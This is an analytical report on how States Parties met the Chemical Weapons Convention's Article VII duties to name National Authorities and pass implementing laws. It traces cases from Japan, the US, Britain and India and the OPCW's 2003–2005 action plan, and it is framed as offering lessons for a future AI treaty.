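# National Authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention: The Article VII Implementation Gap and Its Lessons for an AI Treaty

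## What the Convention requires each government to set up

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It was the first arms-control treaty to combine a ban on an entire class of weapons of mass destruction with a system for checking compliance. The treaty had 193 member countries, which it calls States Parties, in 2025, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* of Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

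The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty. All States Parties belong to the OPCW. They meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, which elects 41 of them to the Executive Council. A permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, collects reports from governments and sends out inspectors.

Member states do much of the work under the Convention. Article VII requires each State Party to name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf, and to write the treaty's bans into its own law. By July 2025, 192 of the 193 members had named an authority, but only 130 had laws that covered the minimum the members had agreed on. Some proposals for an AI treaty would place a similar duty on governments, with a monitoring body in every member country. The Convention provides nearly three decades of evidence on how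 well governments carry out such a duty.

### Why a treaty between governments needs domestic law

Under Article I of the Convention, each State Party undertakes never to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Chemists and trading companies are not parties to the Convention, and in most countries a court could not convict them for breaking a promise that their government made. The Director-General of the OPCW therefore told members in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) that the Convention is "not self-executing" and that each state has to give its obligations effect in its own country. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Bond v. United States* (2014). It read the Convention as creating obligations only for States Parties, which American courts can enforce only through legislation that Congress passes.

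The treaty's prohibitions bind "each State Party", and domestic law extends them to persons. In Britain, section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* provides that "no person" may use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon.

A treaty's effect inside a country depends on the country's legal system. A dualist system keeps international law separate from national law, so a treaty has no domestic effect until the state adopts measures of its own. A monist system treats the two as one body of law, and a ratified treaty prevails over a statute that conflicts with it. The *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001), by the OPCW's legal office, accepted that some monist states may need no separate act if their penal code and customs rules already cover what the Convention requires. But it concluded that most jurisdictions need specific legislation on prohibitions,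 penalties and offences committed abroad.

The reason lies in criminal law. In most legal systems, a court may not punish an act unless the law already made it a crime, nor impose a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the act. The Convention addresses its ban to states and sets no sentence for anybody, leaving national parliaments to define both the crime and the penalty. In India, for example, Section 3 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives the treaty's provisions the force of law, whatever any other law may contain, but the Act still needed its own list of things that no person may do and a chapter of offences and penalties.

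The treaty's inspectors visit private factories as well as government sites, and governments must report every year on what those factories make. Each government therefore needs someone who can demand the figures from companies and get inspectors into the factories.

### Article VII, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 obliges each State Party to "adopt the necessary measures" to carry out its obligations, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Each state can choose the legal form of these measures. The OPCW found in its survey that by 2001 some members had passed a single comprehensive act, others had amended several existing laws, and others had incorporated the whole text of the Convention into national law. States have less choice about the content, because three sub-paragraphs prescribe part of it.

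Sub-paragraph (a) requires each state to prohibit people and companies anywhere on its territory or under its jurisdiction from doing what the Convention forbids states to do. It expressly requires penal legislation, which can impose criminal or administrative sanctions. The body that prepared the OPCW's launch circulated a model law in 1996. Its drafters added the words "own" and "possess", which Article I does not contain, to provide effective sanctions against terrorist use.

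Under sub-paragraph (b) the state may not permit any prohibited activity in a place under its control. Nicholas Sims, a scholar of international relations at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) that "not permit" demands active prevention, as strict as the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in the older treaty on biological weapons. This is an interpretation, since the word "prevent" is missing from the Convention, as Sims acknowledged. But it fits the treaty's purpose better than a reading that lets a government pass a ban and never enforce it. Sims also insisted that national laws must bind officials, soldiers and ministers along with everyone else. The British Act does so in section 37, which campaigners won during the public consultation on the bill.

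Sub-paragraph (c) extends the penal law to the state's own nationals wherever they are, but it covers only individuals, not companies. International law has long allowed a state to try its citizens for crimes committed abroad, but many states use that power only for a short list of offences, so their legislatures have to add chemical weapons explicitly. Some states went further than the treaty requires. India's Act also covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies, and Sweden gave its courts jurisdiction over such crimes regardless of who commits them or where.

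Paragraph 2 obliges States Parties to give one another legal assistance. If a citizen of one country, living in a second, ships the ingredients of a nerve agent to a buyer in a third, prosecutors may need witness statements, searches and an extradition from two other governments. Extradition usually requires double criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. A missing law in one State Party can therefore prevent a prosecution in another, which is one of the better arguments for requiring laws even in countries with no history of chemical weapons. The Convention does not specify how the assistance should work, so States rely on their existing treaties and on case-by-case arrangements.

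Paragraph 3 is a general instruction to give the highest priority to people's safety and to the environment.

Under paragraph 4, each State Party must "designate or establish" a National Authority, the office through which the OPCW and other members deal with that state. The state must notify the OPCW of its National Authority when the Convention enters into force for that state. This notification is the only duty in Article VII with a set date.

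Paragraph 5 requires each State Party to inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. These reports, known as Article VII(5) submissions, are the OPCW's main formal source on what members have done. The paragraph sets no deadline or format for them and does not assign anyone to judge whether the measures are sufficient.

The last two paragraphs oblige the state to protect confidential information that it receives from the OPCW and to cooperate with the Secretariat.

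### Any toxic chemical, unless the purpose is permitted

Article VII requires governments to legislate, but Article VI sets much of what the legislation must contain. Under Article VI(2), each State Party must ensure that people in its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control, develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for purposes the Convention does not prohibit.

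The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Banning everything that fits this definition would outlaw a good part of industry, so the treaty bases the ban on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. For example, chlorine is lawful when it is meant for a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, and its advantage is that it also covers poisons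 that nobody has invented yet.

A rule about intentions is hard to inspect, however, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, the schedules, with different levels of control:

- Schedule 1 holds nerve and blister agents and other chemicals with a history as weapons and almost no peaceful use. A country may have no more than one tonne of them in total.
- Schedule 2 holds toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients for making them) with limited commercial use.
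- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or that serve to make them, but that industry also produces in large quantities.

A fourth category, discrete organic chemicals, covers most carbon compounds. These chemicals are not on any schedule, but a plant that makes them in bulk could often switch to making more dangerous ones.

A site that handles enough of any of these is a declarable facility, which the state must report to the OPCW. Above a higher threshold, the OPCW may also inspect it. The table gives the yearly quantities, along with the notice periods and time limits from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect an inspection.

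| Chemicals | State must declare the site above | OPCW may inspect above | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, other part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
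| Discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| The same, containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

For Schedule 1, any declared production facility is open to inspection at 24 hours' notice and for as long as the work takes.

The schedules determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical, but they do not define the Convention's ban. Sims warned against confusing the two, an easy mistake for a legislator to make because these rules all depend on the schedules. A national law that punishes only the misuse of listed chemicals therefore falls short of the Convention.

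### Naming an authority, giving it powers, paying for it

Paragraph 4 of Article VII requires very little. A government can comply by sending a letter to The Hague that names an existing ministry as its National Authority, without involving its parliament. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) points out that the Convention does not prescribe what form the authority should take or how it should coordinate the other offices involved.

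Legal powers are separate from designation and normally come from a statute. Without one, an official can ask a chemical company what it produced last year, but the company can decline to answer. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers legislators draft clauses that designate the authority in one paragraph and assign it "such powers and budget as may be necessary" in the next.

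India's Act grants far-reaching powers. The authority may demand information from any person if it has reasonable cause to believe the information may be needed to comply with the Convention. Enforcement officers may enter buildings to check whether a company's declaration is correct. The authority may also order a firm to close, or have its water and electricity cut off. But although Parliament passed the Act in August 2000, the government brought most of it into force only on 1 July 2005, more than eight years after the Convention took effect. Even then, it held back the sections that made registration compulsory for producers and traders.

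An authority's staff and money are the hardest things to see from outside. The OPCW's framework advises that an authority needs funds, people and knowledge to do its job, but neither Article VII nor the seven "initial measures" that have served since 2013 as the legal minimum for every member mentions staff or budget. An observer can therefore count the authorities that governments have named, and read the laws, without learning whether those authorities have any staff.

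How much staff an authority needs depends on the country. The OPCW says on its website that one or two people inside a ministry may be enough where there are no chemical weapons and little or no declarable industry, while a state with a large industry or a destruction programme may want a standalone agency. Some countries divide the work among several bodies. In China, a committee of ministries sets policy, an office in the industry ministry runs daily business, and provinces have their own agencies, as do some cities and counties with a lot of chemical industry. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), counted 710 OPCW inspections in the country up to March 2025.

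### One declaration, from the company to the inspectors

The British authority is a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The team deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The report gives detailed figures for declarations, inspections and licences, but none for the team's staff or budget.

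If a British plant made 500 tonnes of acetone, an ordinary solvent, in 2024, Britain has to declare the site. Acetone is not on any schedule, but it is a discrete organic chemical and the quantity is above the 200-tonne threshold. In 2025, 66 British organisations reported production in this category. Nine reported on Schedule 2 chemicals, one on Schedule 1 and none on Schedule 3. Another 253 reported amounts below the international thresholds. The authority asks for these figures because the OPCW also wants national totals, so British companies must report any quantity of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical they make, import or export.

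The company registers in an online database, names its company secretary or registrar as legal contact and fills in a form. The UK National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) explains to Schedule 3 producers that the authority can serve a notice under section 22(1) of the 1996 Act, which requires full and accurate answers by a set date. The department can prosecute those who do not comply.

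Officials then combine the companies' answers into a national declaration. The Convention gives governments 90 days after the end of the year to submit it, and Britain sent its declaration for 2024 through the OPCW's secure data system on 18 March 2025. The acetone plant is then one of the sites worldwide that the OPCW can choose to inspect. An algorithm chooses sites based on the risk suggested by their declared activities and the time since their last inspection.

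If the OPCW picks the plant, it notifies the National Authority at least 120 hours before the inspectors arrive there. The authority telephones the company at once and confirms the details in writing. Its escorts, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, meet the inspectors at one of the designated airports. They check the inspectors' passports, written mandate and sealed equipment, and must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of landing.

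At the plant, the company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. The briefing is important because the declaration contains almost nothing about how the plant works. The inspectors may tour the site before they agree on a plan with the company and the escorts. Then they inspect the plant and its records. They check whether the declaration was accurate, whether there are undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals on site, and whether anyone is diverting scheduled chemicals to a forbidden use. They have 24 hours for a plant of this kind, and up to 24 more to write their report.

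The escorts have to see that the inspectors get everything the Convention entitles them to. They also protect the company's trade secrets and keep the inspectors within the limits of the treaty.

Britain received five inspections in 2025. Three were at plants like the one in the example, and inspectors took samples for analysis at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, one at the country's small Schedule 1 facility and one at the site where it stores and destroys old chemical weapons. None left any issue unresolved.

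The authority also does work, such as licensing, that doesn't involve OPCW inspectors. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations to hold and use Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine or research, and two of them could also produce the chemicals. Before granting such a licence, its staff visit the laboratory with experts from Porton Down, and a police adviser reviews the site's security.

Kiribati, a Pacific island state that lives largely from fishing, has no industry that would require such an apparatus. Its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* creates no new office and gives the main functions to the Secretary of the foreign ministry, the ministry's senior official. Making or using a chemical weapon carries life imprisonment or a fine of a million dollars, penalties as heavy as those in countries with large chemical industries. Nobody may import or export a scheduled chemical without the Secretary's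 consent, and the Secretary can demand information and documents from anyone who may have material relevant to a declaration. If inspectors come, the minister can appoint people to accompany them, and if a site's owner refuses entry, a magistrate can issue a warrant.

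## 1993 to 2003: the treaty takes effect before most national laws exist

Governments had more than four years to prepare between the first signatures in January 1993 and the Convention's entry into force in April 1997. Preparations in The Hague went well. By 1995 a Preparatory Commission had a provisional secretariat of 120 people from 40 countries and a training programme for inspectors, and it was drawing up procedures to protect companies' secrets.

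Progress within each member country depended on its government. Smith (1995) pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism* that many states had no law against producing chemical weapons. Croatia had recently refused to extradite to the United States a person wanted for helping Iran's alleged chemical weapons programme, on the ground that the person had broken no Croatian law. In a commentary published with Smith's, the physician Victor Sidel urged doctors to press their governments to ratify the treaty and create the authority and laws it required.

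By the end of August 1995, 159 countries had signed and 35 had ratified. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, so governments knew the date about six months ahead. Some countries passed their laws early, Australia in 1994, Canada and Japan in 1995, and Britain in 1996. But the Convention does not require countries to pass a law before joining, so a government could ratify first and legislate later.

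### Japan before the Tokyo attack

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. Japan had signed but not yet ratified the Convention, which was not in force anywhere, so the government had broken no obligation. The case shows what police can and cannot do without the kind of law that Article VII requires.

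Japan had no offence that applied to sarin itself, regardless of whether police could prove a plan to kill. Killing people with it was already murder, and making it for that purpose could also count against the Aum sect. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the sarin plant that Aum built in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo, alongside the attacks, and describes the plant's purpose as the murder of an unspecified number of people.

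The laws that parliament passed after the attack indicate which acts earlier law had not covered. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) prohibits the manufacture, possession, transfer and acceptance of chemical weapons. A separate law on sarin took effect on 1 May 1995. According to *Day 41*, an entry in a daily news digest on the case, it also covered importing sarin and buying or selling its raw materials. On this evidence, before these laws a person in Japan could make, import, keep, hand over or receive sarin without committing a specific offence, as long as nobody could tie the act to a crime such as murder.

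Sidel thought the attack "might well have been prevented" if Japan and other countries had moved faster. He argued that the earlier, smaller use of nerve agent could have led to intensive investigations, which were hard to carry out without a law against production.

Later police testimony supports part of this. Aum had already released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 16 November the national police laboratory reported a breakdown product of sarin in soil from around the sect's Yamanashi compound. The police then planned to search the compound over different suspected crimes, the confinement of a former nurse and of an innkeeper. Takashi Kakimi, who had overseen the investigation, said in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) that the police lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in those cases. An account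 published by Japan's Cabinet Office counts six cases that could have justified a search by the end of 1994, but describes the legal grounds for searching all of the sect's sites as thin. If possessing sarin had been a crime, the soil sample would have been evidence of the offence the police wanted to investigate.

The delay gave the sect time to hide its work. After a newspaper scoop on 1 January 1995, its leader ordered his followers to destroy their chemicals, including about 20 litres of sarin, and they disguised the plant as a place of worship. According to the Cabinet Office account, they made the sarin for the subway attack from leftover ingredients.

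A penal law would not have removed the other obstacles. Kakimi's memoir, as summarised in a review titled *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, describes commanders who feared for their officers' lives and a system in which only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction over the sect. Tokyo's much larger force could not join until Aum abducted a man in the capital in February 1995. The police named that crime on the warrant and scheduled the search for 22 March, which turned out to be two days after the attack. A ban on making sarin would not have given Tokyo's detectives jurisdiction in Yamanashi. Kakimi thought that the police could have searched earlier on the suspicion of sarin alone. The missing law was therefore one of several causes of the delay. Sidel's claim that the Convention's measures might have prevented the attack is plausible but impossible to confirm.

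Japan enacted its chemical weapons law on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the attack. The government brought the controls on sarin and similar chemicals into force on 5 May without waiting for the treaty, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a guide by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry for officials in other countries. Japan ratified the Convention later that year, on 15 September.

### The United States joins without a law

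The United States ratified the Convention before passing a law to implement it. It signed on 13 January 1993, and Senate committees held 13 hearings over three Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure they would win. The Senate gave its consent by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. The law that would apply the treaty to American companies was still a draft. In testimony before the vote, the U.S. Commerce Department said it hoped Congress would take up the draft soon afterwards.

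The Senate passed a bill unanimously on 23 May 1997, but it took 17 more months to become law. The House of Representatives put the Senate's text, unchanged, into a large spending act in October 1998, and President Clinton signed the act on 21 October.

Government agencies still had to write the detailed rules. Clinton told them to do so in an executive order of 25 June 1999, which also designated the State Department as the National Authority. Draft rules followed in July. The Commerce Department issued the final rules on 30 December 1999 and gave companies until 30 March 2000 to submit their declarations. These declarations had been due at the OPCW by July 1997. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* described the result as more than two years of "technical" non-compliance and blamed delay and wrangling between agencies. The United States had plenty of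 lawyers and officials who could draft a law, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the delay.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000) announced that the first U.S. industry declarations had reached The Hague by 8 May 2000 and that inspections were due to begin that month. The declarations covered 84 sites with the most sensitive chemicals, and officials were still processing information on an estimated 475 plants that made less sensitive ones. By then the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

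The OPCW had scheduled inspections in the United States for 1999. When it became clear that they could not take place, it moved some of them to other countries, whose governments resented that their chemical industries received more inspections than the American one. Even under the new rules, the Commerce Department, which said it was short of money and staff, planned to host fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted and never more than one team at a time.

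The US law was also contentious. It allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. It prohibits inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis and exempts some by-products and waste streams from reporting. Its defenders wanted to protect national security and trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics feared that other countries would copy the exemptions and weaken inspections everywhere. A count of countries with a law would have included the United States from October 1998, even though its companies had not yet declared anything and the law gave the President a power that the Convention does not recognise.

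### What the questionnaires found

Many other governments, including India, were also late. For several years after 1997, members worried about how many governments were sending their initial declarations late or not at all, a "serious concern" they recalled in the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2003).

The Secretariat had only partial information about national laws, because most States Parties had not submitted the report that Article VII(5) requires. At the end of 2000, more than three and a half years after the treaty took effect, 38% had done so. By December 2001, 59 States Parties, or 41%, had reported. The OPCW's annual report stated that, for the rest, the organisation "does not formally know what their legislative situation is".

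The OPCW's legal office also sent governments questionnaires on their legislation. In May 2001 it published an analysis of the answers on scheduled chemicals, and in August another on national measures to implement the Convention. Because the questionnaires covered particular obligations, they could reveal gaps that a count of laws would hide.

One such obligation is to restrict exports to countries outside the Convention. Members may not sell these countries Schedule 1 chemicals or, since April 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. They may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with an end-user certificate, in which the importing government states that the buyer will use the chemicals for permitted purposes. Sims reported that only 57 of the 86 governments that answered were enforcing the certificate requirement. In the other 29, a trader might have been able to ship the ingredients of a weapon to a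 non-member without that assurance.

Eleven of the 86 governments reported having no legislation to enforce any of the obligations in Article I, which meant they had no law to stop anyone in their country from making chemical weapons. The share among all members was probably higher, since governments that had done nothing had little reason to fill in the questionnaire.

By February 2003, 82 States Parties (55%) had reported their measures, 23 more than fourteen months earlier. But when the legal office examined the laws, it found that only 42 States Parties (28%) had legislation covering all the areas it considered key. The other 108 had no law or a law with gaps, or the Secretariat could not determine their situation.

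Counting reports can overstate compliance, because a government meets its reporting duty by describing whatever measures it has, even if they are inadequate. Here it would have given a figure of 82, about twice the 42 that the legal office found by reading the laws.

### Why Sims thought the gap dangerous

Sims published his paper in April 2003, just before the first conference to review the whole Convention. He called the state of implementation "unacceptable" and a danger to the treaty.

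Such laws give the National Authority and the OPCW the powers they need. They restrict the trade in chemicals, oblige companies to provide information, and settle inspectors' rights and immunities before the first team arrives. The American delay supports Sims on this point, because even a rich country that had ratified the treaty could not open its industry to routine inspection until it had a law and implementing rules.

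National laws also allow the state to find, prosecute and punish offenders. Governments negotiated the Convention mainly out of fear of one another's arsenals, but by 2003 many of them worried at least as much about terrorists. Sims pointed to a British case then under way, in which prosecutors had brought charges under the Chemical Weapons Act after traces of ricin, a plant poison, were reportedly found in north London. They could do so before anyone was hurt, whereas the Japanese police in 1994 could not bring charges over sarin alone.

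Sims admitted that his remaining purpose for national laws was "more nebulous". He thought that such a law ties the treaty into a country's legal system and creates officials and institutions with an interest in the treaty's success. The law and these people would be one more obstacle for a later government that wanted to abandon the Convention. He claimed only that the effect might help "at the margins", and he argued from a general view of how treaties work, without citing cases.

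Sims insisted that national prohibitions must be as broad as the Convention's, both in the chemicals they cover and in the people they bind. A narrower law may expose the state to accusations that it is violating the treaty.

The British campaigners who won the clause binding officials and soldiers could point to Australia's 1994 Act and Canada's 1995 Act, both of which bind the Crown. Sims concluded from this that countries can learn from one another's laws even when their constitutions differ.

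His remedies were mild compared with his diagnosis, and included no deadline or penalty. He wanted the conference to urge governments to legislate without delay, check their existing laws against the legal office's analysis, and close gaps between jurisdictions that terrorists might exploit. He also wanted the Secretariat to keep reporting on the quality of laws as well as their number.

### The First Review Conference asks for a plan

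The review took place in The Hague from 28 April to 9 May 2003, six years after the Convention took effect. Of the 151 States Parties, 113 attended. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2003), a journal on chemical and biological arms control, reported that more than twenty raised national implementation in their statements.

The conference's figures, set beside those of the legal office, show how far members had got with different duties.

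| Duty | States Parties that had done it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the declaration on chemical weapons | All but two | End of 2002 |
| Notify the OPCW of a National Authority | 115 of 151 | May 2003 |
| Report national laws and measures | 82 (55%) | February 2003 |
| Have laws covering all key areas | 42 (28%) | February 2003 |

Compliance was lowest where governments had the most domestic work to do. A country without chemical weapons can complete the weapons declaration within one ministry, but a comprehensive law needs drafters, several ministries and usually a vote in parliament. Thirty-six members had still not notified the OPCW of a National Authority.

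The conference warned that states without adequate laws might be unable to enforce the ban or help other members with prosecutions. According to the OPCW report, the Executive Council had also been discussing legislation in its working group on terrorism. But the members added that the duty to legislate came from the Convention itself, so it applied even to a government that said it had no terrorists.

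The conference noted that more than a fifth of States Parties had lost their vote in the OPCW because they were behind on their financial contributions. The Convention does not automatically suspend a state's vote for failing to pass the laws that Article VII requires.

The members first asked governments that had not finished to tell the OPCW, before the next regular session of the Conference, how far they had got, what problems they had met and what help they needed. They then agreed to develop a "plan of action" at that session, aimed at "fostering" full implementation by all members. They also asked the Council to monitor progress and, "at an appropriate time", to recommend "measures to ensure compliance with Article VII", but they did not specify the time or the measures. The plan was more urgent, because the Council had to agree on a recommendation at its session in late September if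 the Conference was to adopt the plan in October.

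## 2003 to 2005: the action plan and its deadline

The Council agreed on its recommendation on 21 October 2003, a day after the Conference opened its yearly session, and the Conference adopted the plan on 24 October. The last substantive point to negotiate was what members would do about a state that did not comply. On 9 October the Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter, met the ambassadors of the United States, Britain, India and Iran to settle it. They agreed on "any necessary measures if appropriate", according to US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), a leaked diplomatic cable, though the Indian and Iranian ambassadors still needed approval from their capitals. In the final text, members promised to consider "any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary", which, like the earlier wording, left them free to take no measures.

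### How the plan was supposed to work

The decision, the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), starts from the view that many governments had not complied because they had difficulty doing so. The Conference therefore asked the Secretariat to identify what was preventing each of them from complying. The Secretariat was to report to the Council by March 2004 on the problems it had identified, the help governments needed, and how much of that help the OPCW and its members could provide.

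The Secretariat began with little information. In July 2003 it wrote to 97 governments asking for the details that the review conference had requested. It then sent reminders by fax, e-mail and telephone, and its staff met 67 delegations. By 11 September only 33 governments had replied, according to the OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003).

These replies and earlier letters describe very different situations. Dominica had no law on chemical weapons but believed it could prosecute offenders under its Biological Weapons Act. The Cook Islands had a draft law but had to deal with more urgent business first. Burundi listed seven stages its bill would have to pass, from the foreign minister to the president. Benin asked the Secretariat to send a team to teach its officials how to draft the law.

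The next step was to match needs with offers. Governments that wanted help were to tell the Secretariat what kind they needed, and those that could help were to say what they could offer, in both cases "preferably before 1 March 2004".

Each government that had not finished was also to set "realistic target dates" for its remaining steps, all before a common deadline, the Conference's session of November 2005. By then it should have named a National Authority, adopted the necessary laws and administrative measures, including penal legislation, and sent the Secretariat the full text. Article VII(5) does not require governments to send the full text, but having it would let the OPCW's lawyers check what a law covered.

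The Secretariat was to report on progress to every second session of the Council and to the Conference in 2004. The Conference would review progress that year and again in November 2005, when it would also decide whether to take measures "to ensure compliance by all States Parties".

### What was binding, and who paid

Article VII already required every member to name an authority and pass laws. The plan added a deadline of November 2005, but in softer language. The Conference agreed that it was "imperative" for governments to act by then and called on them to "make every effort" to keep to the timetable, but it set no penalty for missing the date. It also stated that the deadline was without prejudice to the Convention's own timelines, so a government that was already late could not claim it now had until 2005.

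Asking for help, offering it and giving money were all voluntary. The plan placed its firmest commitments on the Secretariat, which had to analyse, assist and report, and on the Conference, which undertook to hold the two reviews.

The plan had no fund of its own, so the Secretariat had to carry it out with the OPCW's regular budget, to which all members contribute, and any voluntary contributions from individual members. The 2004 budget was about 73.2 million euros, according to a US cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. During negotiations over that budget, Pfirter asked for a 7.36% increase and proposed using savings to add 250,000 euros for cooperation and assistance. The US Embassy in The Hague reported that the European Union's members refused to accept an increase of that size.

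Norway gave 77,500 euros, which paid for two legal workshops and a regional meeting in Africa during 2005, according to an OPCW addendum on the plan's results. The European Union and several member states also funded specific projects, and other governments contributed experts or training courses. Governments that received help still had to pay their own drafters and officials. In 2004 the Secretariat expected to meet all formal requests, except those for financial assistance, by the end of the year.

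### A slow first year

Scott Spence, a lawyer, was the Harvard Sussex Program's researcher at the OPCW and had written its kit for drafting national laws. In *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, Spence (2005) followed the plan up to December 2004 to find out whether members of the biological weapons treaty could use it as a model. He also summarised several progress reports that the OPCW had not made public.

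The first of these reports, in March 2004, described slow progress. Few governments had formally responded to the plan, and few had offered to help others. Early that year, the US Embassy The Hague (2004) reported in another leaked cable that a lawyer in the OPCW Secretariat's legal office was too busy with daily duties to oversee a new network of volunteer legal experts. One suggestion was for a member state to lend the office an expert at no charge.

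The target dates that governments set for themselves did not work as intended. By the end of October 2004, a year into the plan, 46 governments had told the Secretariat what steps they would take or when they would take them, while 114 still lacked complete laws. Most of the 46 gave too little detail for the Secretariat to plan its help around their dates. At the end of August, 20 governments had neither taken any of the steps nor set a date.

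Demand for help grew faster than the Secretariat could meet it. As many as 60 states had received some assistance by the end of October, and 26 had offered or provided it. But the Secretariat had put off 14 informal requests until 2005 and could take on no more in 2004. It told members that its largest problem was being unable to follow up systematically after the first round of help. After a workshop, a country might have draft legislation and a few trained officials, but it then had to get the draft through ministries and parliament without much further support from the Secretariat.

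The number of members with laws covering all key areas rose from 51 to 52 in that first year. When the Council discussed the plan in October 2004, India's delegation said it was disappointed with the progress, and the United States pressed for a separate recommendation to the Conference, according to Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, another US cable. Russia, Japan and Iran also spoke in favour of doing more. The Conference responded on 30 November with further encouragement, but no new consequence for governments that had set no dates. It also asked the Secretariat to list, before each Council session, who had requested help, who had offered it and what had resulted.

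Spence thought the count of complete laws "somewhat misleading", because several governments had drafts in parliament or under review by the OPCW's lawyers. He advised the members of the biological weapons treaty that an appeal from a conference might achieve little unless they also created a body, such as an interim secretariat, to do the work. He added that the main responsibility lay with each government, and the first year supports him on this, even though the OPCW had a permanent staff.

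### Where members stood at the deadline

Work sped up in 2005, when the Secretariat made 41 of its 65 assistance visits under the plan, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). By 17 October, when the Secretariat closed its count for the November session, 107 states had received help of some kind.

The OPCW's lawyers counted a country's laws as covering all key areas if they did six things:

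- prohibit and punish the activities that Article I forbids
- apply to the country's nationals abroad
- define chemical weapons as broadly as the Convention does
- punish breaches of the rules on chemicals in all three schedules
- enforce the end-user certificates for Schedule 3 exports to non-members
- punish companies that fail to report what they must declare.

The table shows the position before and after the plan. The October 2003 figures also appear as a baseline in the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Twelfth Session* (2007). Because membership grew by 20 in two years, the last column gives separate 2005 figures for the 155 countries that had joined by the day the plan was adopted. That count includes Afghanistan, for which the Convention took effect that day.

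| | All members, October 2003 | All members, November 2005 session (count of 17 October) | Members that joined by 24 October 2003, position in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Parties | 154 | 174 | 155 |
| National Authority named | 126 (82%) | 147 (84%) | 140 (90%) |
| Article VII(5) report submitted | 94 (61%) | 105 (60%) | 104 (67%) |
| Laws covering all key areas | 51 (33%) | 59 (34%) | 59 (38%) |

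The percentages for the whole membership hardly changed, partly because new members joined. Of the 19 countries that joined after the plan began, seven had named an authority, one had reported its measures and none had complete laws. The OPCW later objected that a country's decision to join should not lower the measured rate of compliance, and recalculated its earlier percentages using the current number of members. But this method counts countries that had not yet joined in 2003 as non-compliant in that year. Tracking the same 155 countries throughout avoids both problems, and by that measure the share with complete laws rose by about five percentage points.

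Even without the newcomers, countries would have missed the deadline, because 96 of the 155 older members still lacked complete laws. Across the whole membership, the number of countries without complete laws rose from 103 to 115.

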